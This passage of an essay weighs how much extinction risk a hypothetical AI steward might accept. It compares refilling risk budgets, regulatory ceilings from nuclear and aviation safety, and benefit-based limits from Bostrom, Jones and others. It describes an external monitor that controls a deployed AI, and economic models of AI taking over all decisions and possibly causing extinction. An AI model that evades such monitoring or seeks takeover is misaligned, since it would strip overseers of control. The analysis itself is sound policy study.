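In the reactor case, survival reduces how much of the risk budget later acts use, because it is evidence that they are safe. The critic goes further and argues that survival also removes past acts from the budget. Someone who plans on Thursday to drive to the cinema on Friday takes on perhaps a 1 in 10 million risk of death. On this view, once the driver is home unharmed on Saturday, they have a whole life to risk again. A Russian roulette player who survives a pull likewise has all of the future left.

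SquirrelInHell insists that the charge stands because it measures the share of possible futures that the act spoiled, and surviving in one of them doesn't restore the rest.

The logarithm can't settle the dispute over whether past risk should affect a present decision, and neither can any better way of calculating that risk. It gives seven pulls the same total risk however the player counts them, but a player who has survived all seven has just as much future as one who never played, even though the budget still shows 1.28 used.

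Suppose a steward starts with a 10% risk budget and has used nine-tenths of it by the year 3000, without a catastrophe. Its makers chose 10% because they thought a 90% chance of survival was good enough. People in the year 3000 who agree with them have just as much reason to start a new 10% budget. But if people did this every century, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, which the makers would not have accepted.

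A budget that refills therefore doesn't limit the total risk. One that doesn't refill will make the steward refuse a project in 3000 that it would have approved in 2100, even though the dangers and benefits are the same. Bostrom's exchange rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on past risks. The steward weighs each risk against the whole remaining future, so it makes the same decision about identical projects at different times, as long as about as much future remains.

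The critic seems right about any single decision, since past risks can't be undone and so shouldn't affect it. A budget that never refills makes more sense as a promise. The makers impose it because they expect each later generation, or the steward itself, to find good reasons for one more exception. Ord's phrase "non-renewable resource" fits that reading. Under such a promise, the steward will sometimes turn down a project that is worth its risk.

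### A budget for one AI system

Engineers have begun to talk about risk budgets for individual AI systems. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe an external monitor that estimates how dangerous a deployed AI has become and intervenes when the estimate is too high. They divide the system's allowed risk into separate limits for its data, hardware and models. If the data looks dangerous, the monitor might cut off a source, and if the model looks dangerous, the monitor might switch to a safer one or require human approval for important decisions.

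Each component has to stay within its own limit. If only the sum had to stay below B, a dangerous model could pass because the hardware was very safe.

Banerjee and Raju also divide a probability of failure among components and time steps. If operators will accept a probability δ that any component exceeds its limit during the next T steps, they can allow each of the three components a probability of δ/(3T) at each step. With δ at 1% and T at 1,000, that is 1 in 300,000. The critic of risk contracts objected to adding probabilities this way, but here the sum can only overstate the true risk, so the error is on the safe side. The guarantee depends on accurate estimates and effective interventions, and operators would have to establish both for each system.

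This is still far from a budget for civilisation. The method covers only one system, so a thousand systems could each stay within their limits while the total risk to humanity grew. It also defines risk as expected harm. If harm means deaths, a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone alive counts the same as one certain death, and the loss of future generations doesn't count unless someone adds it to the definition of harm.

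The allowance δ also resets. The guarantee always covers the next T steps, so a system that gets through one period without a violation starts the next with a full allowance. Over 100 such periods at 1% each, the chance of no violation could be as low as 37%. The limits on data, hardware and models are in practice risk ceilings, because a system could run just below all of them for a century without using any of them up.

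## Ceilings borrowed from nuclear and aviation safety

A risk ceiling is easier to apply than a risk budget, because a steward compares each project's risk with a fixed number instead of keeping a running total. Regulators have decades of practice with ceilings. They decide how often a reactor core may melt or an airliner's controls may fail, and designers must change any design that exceeds the limit. Several people have tried to derive a limit for human extinction from rules like these. Their answers range from 1 in 10,000 a year to less than 1 in 10^22, depending on which rule they start from and how they extend it.

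### How regulators chose their numbers

*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2025 history of its limits, reports that regulators before 1975 had no method for calculating how likely a reactor accident was. They made pessimistic assumptions, required several layers of protection, and never directly answered the question of how safe was safe enough.

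After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, two inquiries urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain its safety philosophy. In 1986 it adopted two numerical objectives, which it has never changed. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of sudden death in all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year. Within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. The Commission thought these limits low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry.

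A neighbour's chance of dying is hard to calculate, so the agency also gives engineers two targets for the reactor itself. Serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release of radioactive material, which would reach people nearby before they could evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The tenfold gap means that the containment building can fail in at most one core-damage accident in ten. At that rate of releases, a neighbour's risk stays within 1 in 2 million a year as long as a release would kill that person no more than one time in 20. The 1 in 10,000 figure limits only core damage, the first of three things that must go wrong before a neighbour dies, so anyone who used it as a limit for extinction would be applying a limit on the first step to the final harm.

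The core-damage target also allows some accidents. When the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed the same figure in 1981, it aimed to limit accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to about one in several decades across all the reactors it expected. Two engineers at General Atomics considered the whole American nuclear programme. They reasoned that an accident with a frequency below 1 in a million per reactor-year was 99% certain never to happen during it, which implies a programme of about 10,000 reactor-years. The same reasoning applied to a million years of human history gives a limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

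*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, combines a ceiling on risk with a duty to keep improving safety. The ceiling is based on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, however much other people would gain from the danger. HSE considers a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public and above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. Below 1 in a million a year, it considers the risk broadly acceptable. For comparison, HSE notes that people face a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, and that mains electricity kills roughly one person in a million a year while saving many more.

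Between the two lines, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable by adding precautions until the cost of the next one would grossly outweigh its benefit. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for this comparison. Above the upper line, operators must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards.

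The upper limits are rarely a constraint in practice. In 1999–2000, farming, forestry and related work killed about 1 worker in 13,000, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Safety depends mostly on the duty to keep improving and the good practice that has grown up around it.

Aviation's ceiling is a much smaller number, measured per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the American rule for failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing". Each such failure condition may have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a method for calculating that probability as an average.

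The one-in-a-billion limit comes from past accident rates. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, explains that airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

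Most of these limits take no account of how many people die at once. In 1985, the NRC's advisory committee described the cancer objective as a limit on individual risk because it didn't depend on the number of people affected. For disasters, regulators use a societal risk curve, which shows the highest yearly frequency they will tolerate for accidents that kill N or more people. HSE sets one point on such a curve by treating an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

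That point became a national criterion, but it comes from a political decision about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After studies of the danger and some improvements, Parliament discussed the remaining risk and ministers judged it just tolerable.

The Dutch curve is steeper, with the allowed frequency falling a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. It limits accidents that kill N or more people to a frequency of 10^-3/N^2 a year, which is 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more.

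### From one plant to everyone alive

If an event that would kill everyone has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, each person's annual risk of dying from it is also 1 in 10,000, which is no more than Britain allows a chemical plant to impose on its nearest neighbour. A limit on individual risk would therefore permit it, even though the average toll would be 800,000 deaths a year and humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

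The aviation limit is hourly and must be converted to a yearly one. A craft that was always in flight would spend 8,760 hours a year in the air, so a single failure condition at the limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of destroying it each year. The craft has about 100 such conditions, which together raise the risk to about 1 in 1,100 a year. Adding accidents from every other cause, at the old rate of one per million hours, would raise it to about 1 in 115. A limit for humanity based on aviation's strictest-sounding number can therefore be looser than the 0.1% a year in the Stern Review.

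A societal risk curve is a more natural starting point for a catastrophe because it counts the dead. Suppose a regulator tolerates accidents that kill N₀ people with frequency F₀. The limit for N deaths is then

F = F₀ × (N₀/N)^a,

where the exponent a determines how fast the limit falls as the toll rises. With the British figures of 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year, an exponent of 1 gives about 1.25 × 10^-12 a year for 8 billion deaths. The Dutch formula gives about 1.6 × 10^-23, which is 80 billion times stricter.

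| Rule | Highest annual risk of extinction | Average deaths per year at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Aviation limit for one failure condition, always in flight | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| US objective for sudden deaths near a reactor | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| British 50-death criterion, in proportion | 1.25 × 10^-12 | 0.01 |
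| Dutch curve | 1.6 × 10^-23 | about 10^-13 |

The biggest difference between the fourth and fifth rows is that the British criterion takes into account how many people an accident would kill. Both regulators want to keep people safe from industrial accidents, but their limits for extinction differ by a factor of 400,000.

Between the last two rows, the exponent is mainly responsible. At 50 deaths the Dutch limit is already 500 times stricter than the British one, and the remaining factor of 160 million comes from squaring N. Starting from the British point alone, the choice of exponent changes the answer as follows:

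| Exponent | Ten times as many deaths must be | Annual limit for 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no rarer | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 | 10 times rarer | 1.25 × 10^-12 |
| 1.2 | 16 times rarer | 3 × 10^-14 |
| 2 | 100 times rarer | 8 × 10^-21 |

(The 1.2 is the "risk aversion" coefficient that the NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 for accidents with many early deaths, here read as an exponent.)

The exponent makes a modest difference for the accidents regulators deal with. Going from 50 to 500 deaths, simple proportion makes the limit 10 times stricter, and squaring makes it 100 times stricter. Extinction would kill roughly 100 million times as many people as a 50-death accident, and no regulator chose an exponent with a loss that large in mind.

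With an exponent of 1, every death counts equally. With an exponent of 2, each death in an extinction counts 160 million times as much as a death in a 50-person accident. If future lives count, extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths, but that extra loss does not depend on the square of the present population.

Restating a risk limit in different terms can change how strict it is, even within one agency. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, as a simpler stand-in for its health objectives. When its staff tried to define such a release, they found that any definition would make the rule several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives. The agency gave up on the definition in 1993. It was comparing limits for the same reactors and the same neighbours, with years of analysis to draw on, while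 someone who extends a curve from 50 deaths to 8 billion has only the formula.

### Limits proposed for the species

The oldest number comes from the project that built the first atomic bomb. Physicists at Los Alamos had considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

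Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no such calculation. The Los Alamos report gave physical reasons why it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

Compton's figure of three in a million is still meaningful as a limit, since he apparently never disowned it. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. It equals about three years of natural risk on Ord's estimate. Compton was also deciding during a world war, and HSE accepts that people may tolerate different risks in war and in peace.

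The next argument was about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999 some people worried that it might create a negatively charged "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of strange matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of them, and astronomers don't see stars turning into strange matter at any significant rate.

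A group associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk over the ten-year life of Brookhaven's collider was at most 2 in 100 million. They called this a safe and stringent bound. Brookhaven's own reviewers based their bounds on the Moon's survival, and their revised figures ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

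Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the CERN group's bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. Kent guessed that most people would accept at most about ten deaths, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 600 million. The leader of the CERN panel, Alvaro de Rujula, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

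The multiplication isn't absurd, but the comparison with certain deaths is complicated because governments approve programmes that will predictably kill people. At HSE's accident rate for construction at the time, about 1 in 21,000 a year, a programme that employs 100,000 builders for ten years will kill about 47 of them. However, builders take the risk knowingly and are paid for it. Nobody asked the world's population about the collider, so Kent's comparison with deaths among the general public is the better one.

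Kent then looked for a limit in existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the annual risk from a nuclear waste site to be below 1 in a million for the people most exposed. Kent assumed that an accident at such a site would typically kill about five people. To keep the average number of deaths the same, the risk of killing 6 billion people must be below about 10^-15 a year. Even the CERN group's bound is 2 × 10^-9 a year, about 2 million times that limit.

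Kent's limit depends heavily on the figure of five people. The board set a limit on the risk to an individual, and the size of the group came from the habits and location of those who live near waste sites. If accidents there typically killed 5,000 people, the same argument would give a limit of about 10^-12, close to the British criterion when scaled in proportion. If Kent had applied the board's limit to each individual and ignored the number of victims, his limit would have been 1 in a million.

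Kent's stricter limit also counts future people. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction now would prevent 10^17 lives. That is about 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls to about 10^-22 a year. This is close to the Dutch curve by coincidence, since the Dutch formula doesn't count future people.

The astronomical evidence set only an upper bound on the collider's risk, and the true risk could have been zero. Kent complained that physicists had declared the bounds adequate without asking what would be adequate. In their first draft, Brookhaven's reviewers described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, but by then, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original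 draft.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed another rule, the "asteroid test", which permits an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might not kill everyone, so the limit would be about 1 in a billion a year. Kent doesn't see why one danger should excuse another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling bystanders a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway.

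The American reactor objectives have a similar form, since they limit added risk to 0.1% of the risk people already face. Applied to Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, 1 in a million a year, that rule also gives 1 in a billion a year. Applied to his estimate of the total risk over the next hundred years, it gives about 1 in 550,000 a year. The rule therefore allows more added risk when people have made the world more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same problem among AI developers who compare a new model with existing ones. Each model may add little risk while the total keeps rising. A steward that used a relative limit would have to fix the baseline permanently, preferably at the natural rate.

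*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) bases a ceiling for AI risk on the accident rate in commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price, a philosopher, calls this rate a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 expected deaths.

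Price doesn't specify what corresponds to a flight. If it is the launch of a powerful new system, a thousand launches at the limit would carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. Still, even an imprecise limit is enough to decide some cases. The median risk estimate at the 2026 summit was 25%, and if AI accounts for even a tiny part of that, its risk exceeds Price's limit.

### The case for borrowing

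Even the loosest row in the table, the British limit, is useful as a minimum standard. If it is wrong to expose one person to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for the benefit of others, it can't be right to expose everyone to a greater one. That argument needs no assumptions about future generations or the value of distant galaxies. Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is equivalent to about 18 times the limit, although it includes catastrophes that people would survive. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction alone, 1.3 in 10,000 a year, is also slightly above the limit.

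Borrowed limits also have the advantage of having been chosen before the project came up. Kent wanted society to agree on limits for catastrophic risk well before any experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the result. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies would find it harder to persuade themselves that a risk was acceptable if they had already written down how much was too much. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits. An AI steward could be in a similar position to the companies if it had its own reasons to want a project approved.

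The British system also offers a way out of the steward's original difficulty. The physics experiment with a one in a trillion chance of destroying the world falls just within the British criterion, extended in proportion, if the whole risk occurs in one year. The steward could therefore approve it, but would still have to ask whether the physicists could cheaply make it safer. HSE values preventing a death at £1 million, so the lives of 8 billion people come to £8 × 10^15, and removing a one in a trillion risk to them is worth £8,000. An operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the steward might insist on precautions costing several times £8,000.

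This is a sensible way to treat tiny risks, because the steward neither ignores them nor forbids everything, and it puts more effort into larger ones. But the result depends heavily on whose lives are counted. With Kent's estimate of future lives, the same precaution would be worth £80 billion, which is probably more than the experiment is worth. HSE's £1 million figure also comes from decisions about new roads, and the agency considers higher values appropriate for risks that people particularly dread.

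### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators can check their limits against experience. If an average flight lasts two hours, the world's airlines fly 10 million hours about every seven weeks, so regulators will soon see if a fleet's system failures exceed the limit. Nobody can check an extinction limit of 1 in 100 million a year this way, because anyone alive to check will have seen no human extinction.

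Regulators have also learned from accidents what to regulate. Three Mile Island led to the American safety objectives. In Britain, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and three years later the government began to license adventure centres, although the measured risk had been low. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 led the NRC to reconsider how it treats economic damage, but it decided only to update its methods, not to add an objective. A society can tolerate a limit that is somewhat too loose if it will survive to tighten it. Nobody could correct a limit after extinction, so a limit on extinction risk has to be right from the start.

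HSE applies the 50-death rule directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If the rule doesn't reliably extend to a dam, extending it to the whole human race deserves little trust. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", which is a reason to doubt that any probability taken from industry would settle how much existential risk is tolerable.

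Most of the limits apply to each source of danger separately. A thousand projects, each with an annual extinction risk of 1 in a million, would together leave humanity with about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, even though the steward had found each one broadly acceptable. An applicant could also divide a dangerous project into several smaller ones, each below the limit.

The aviation limit avoids much of this trouble because regulators started with a total for the whole aircraft and then divided it. A steward could do the same. If it wanted the total annual hazard from permitted projects to stay below 1 in 100 million, and expected 100 dangerous projects to run at once, it could allow each one 1 in 10 billion. This works only if the estimated number of projects is about right. Aviation's figure of 100 failure conditions per aircraft is a rough assumption, and a design with 300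 at the limit would have three times the intended total. Nobody can list the dangerous technologies of the next thousand years, so the steward would have to count its permits and tighten the limit as they accumulated. It would therefore need a running total, the same requirement that made a budget harder to use.

Regulators can usually refuse a project without putting anyone in much greater danger. A country that turns down a nuclear plant can generate electricity another way, and one of the NRC's general goals is for nuclear power to be no more dangerous than the alternatives. A steward that refuses a project leaves humanity facing the background risk. A ceiling ignores this because, like the budget in a risk contract, it gives a project no credit for the dangers it removes. A project that carried a one-off risk of 1 in 1,000 but removed all of Ord's annual risk of 1.8 in 1,000 would break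 every limit in the table, yet after about seven months humanity would have faced less total risk with it than without it. Ceilings suit projects that bring convenience or knowledge, but they can do harm when the project is itself a safety measure.

The regulators also rely on their numbers much less than a steward would if it applied a borrowed ceiling automatically. HSE calls its criteria guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and allows exceptions even in the unacceptable band. The NRC decided in 1990 that uncertainties were too large for its numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards, so it uses them to judge whether its regulations are strict enough overall. Koessler and colleagues likewise think a risk limit for AI should inform decisions without determining them.

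Finally, these limits mostly cover deaths. The NRC has no objective for the loss of land, even though its staff pointed out after Chernobyl that contamination can do major harm to society. A steward that watched only for deaths could stay within every limit in the table while banning new technology forever or letting a permanent tyranny take hold.

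## Weighing extinction risk against the benefits of progress

The fourth answer makes the acceptable level of risk depend on what people stand to gain. Unlike a risk ceiling or a simple risk budget, it takes a project's benefits into account. A patient might refuse a 5% chance of dying to have a mole removed but accept the same chance to have a failing heart repaired.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the extinction risk of launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, against the benefits. He likens the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where other writers have likened it to Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. If the launch goes well, he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

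The paper takes a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one, which produced Bostrom's earlier limit of one in a billion, for future work.

### How the limit reaches 97%

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it kills everyone at once with probability x. Then launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average and never launching gives them 40, so launching is better whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

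The general rule allows for changes in the quality of life as well. With a constant yearly mortality m, a person lives 1/m years on average. Let m0 and q0 be mortality and quality of life without superintelligence, and m1 and q1 the same after a successful launch. Refusing is worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1, so launching is better if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

| Years left after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good |
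|---|---|---|
| 40 (no gain) | 0% | 50% |
| 41 | 2.4% | 51% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 98.6% |

A steward could apply the same rule to any project. The physics experiment with a one in a trillion chance of destroying the world would be acceptable if it lengthened the average life by about a thousandth of a second. A treatment that gave a million dying people another 40 years each would justify an extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000. On the impersonal view, the limit for saving a million people would be 1 in 10^24, because the 10^30 future lives of a fully settled supercluster would be at stake.

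Under the rule, a failed launch has a value of zero, as if everyone died. Some failures could be worse than death, such as permanent enslavement. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

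### When to stop waiting

The 97% limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom adds a model in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the two balance when the risk reaches

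(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where r is the continuous rate of safety progress, roughly the fraction by which the risk falls each year. Anyone facing a higher risk should wait, and anyone facing a lower one should launch. With a 3% discount rate, which makes a year of life worth about 3% less for each year it lies in the future, the denominator becomes m0 + r + 0.03.

The table applies these formulas to a launch that would carry a 50% risk of extinction today.

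| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait | Launch once risk is below, with 3% discounting | Wait, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 37% | 29 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 23% | 15 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 15% | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years | 3.2% | 4 years |

Without discounting, the waits are longest when progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths it involves, and when progress is very fast, a short wait is enough.

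Discounting makes people more cautious here because the danger is immediate, while most of the benefit lies centuries away. It also cuts the now-or-never limit from 97% to 44%. If life after a launch is twice as good, the threshold at 5% progress and 3% discounting rises from 23% to 37%. The threshold can't rise above 52% however good life becomes, because people would then care almost only about reaching the new era, and at higher risks waiting improves their chances. If life would be ten times as good, discounting encourages haste instead, because it makes people less willing to wait.

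These thresholds imply that, when extinction risk is already low, avoiding one year of delay is worth about 2.4 percentage points of added risk. That is 24 million times as much risk as Bostrom's 2003 rate would allow.

That figure is too high for short delays. A constant mortality that leaves people 40 years on average kills 2.5% of them every year, or 200 million people. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population, because most people now alive will die late in the 40 years and beyond. With the real death rate, a year's delay is worth about 0.7 percentage points of risk, and the threshold at 5% progress without discounting falls from 32% to about 12%. (For waits of several decades the truth lies somewhere between, since the people now alive will die faster as they age.)

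In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and slows again as they run out of easy improvements. Most of the scenarios then favour a pause of months or a few years between building superintelligence and deploying it widely. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the decision-maker runs safety tests, then launches early if the results are good and waits if they are bad. These tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

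Bostrom warns that pauses can go wrong, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes or by becoming permanent. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group may find its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally prevent these repeated delays, so he worries more about a single dominant actor with wide discretion over timing, which an AI steward would be.

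### More money or more years

Longer life accounts for nearly all of Bostrom's 97%. Economists who study the same trade-off usually start with consumption, and their limits on acceptable risk depend on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones, a Stanford economist, says he made up the risk figures for illustration. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of exp(0.1T), and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−0.01T).

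Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, divided by annual consumption, is less than growth divided by risk, which is 10 here. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so the value of life is about 6 times consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra money. They should therefore stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

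How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, a measure of how fast additional consumption loses value. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. With a curvature of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have run a 2% risk.

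The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk a year, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so nobody should switch it on at all.

Jones's second model has a one-off extinction risk instead. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for faster growth, for immediate infinite wealth, and for each of these with the death rate cut in half.

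| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little in the lower rows because utility has an upper bound whenever the curvature is above 1. At a curvature of 2, Jones's figures give an average American a utility of 6 today, on a scale where death is 0 and the upper bound is 7. Infinite wealth would therefore raise utility by only a sixth. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain anyway, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is at most 1 in 14.

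This bound doesn't apply to longer lives, because extending life and lowering extinction risk both reduce a person's chance of dying. Halving the death rate justifies a 25% extinction risk even without any gain in wealth. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that superintelligence is worth a large risk to existing people only if it lets them live much longer.

Jones also finds that a planner who cares more about the distant future might accept a higher risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the highest risk the planner would accept falls towards zero as the planner becomes more patient. If AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. This result assumes that humanity can never have those longer lives without taking the risk. If people could reach them safely a hundred years later, refusing the risk would only mean losing the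 benefits for those hundred years, and a patient planner would tolerate very little risk to avoid the delay.

### A more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between two worlds on humanity's behalf. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40% a year. If the AI's goals are compatible with human flourishing, people enjoy the growth forever. If they are not, everyone dies at once. Growiec and Prettner don't include longer lives among the benefits.

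The planner's utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, θ is risk aversion (the same quantity as Jones's curvature), and death counts as zero. With growth of 30%, the highest tolerable risks of immediate extinction are as follows.

| Risk aversion | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | undefined | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty |
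| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

(One entry is undefined because both worlds have infinite value.)

At a risk aversion of 0.7, growth makes the good outcome infinitely valuable, so any chance of it is worth taking. Growiec and Prettner consider a value above 1 more realistic. Their baseline of 1.5, with a 3% discount rate, limits the acceptable extinction risk to 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. The drop from 45% comes from the same upper bound on utility that limits the value of money in Jones's model. A patient planner takes more risk when utility can grow without limit and less when it can't.

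The low limits also depend on an assumption about how far people already are above subsistence. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, that puts people at 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so growth can barely raise their utility further. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. If this ratio of consumption to subsistence is instead set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the same formulas at a 3% discount rate give limits of 59%, 16% and 8% for risk aversions of 1, 1.5 and 2.

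Higher risk aversion still makes the planner more cautious, but the 0.28% figure deserves little weight because a steward's makers could raise it to 16% by choosing a different point at which life stops being worth living.

Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that serves people well at first and destroys them later. In the baseline case, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. Few people would want a steward to reason like this. The planner does so because a 3% discount rate makes everything that happens after 196 years worth only about 0.3% of the total, so it is cautious about extinction now but gives almost no weight to humanity's long-term survival.

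When the danger instead grows with the economy towards a fixed maximum, the baseline planner tolerates an annual hazard of at most about 1 in 11,000. This is close to the British limit on risk to a member of the public, but the two calculations are unrelated.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that economists estimate risk aversion from how individuals handle their own money, and that nobody knows whether those estimates apply to the survival of the species. They suspect people should be more averse to extinction than to their own deaths, since a population can replace individuals who die. They also fear that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks.

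### Tolerating a risk and paying to reduce it

A tolerable risk can still be worth reducing, so British regulators require operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending such a reduction would justify. American agencies and economists typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

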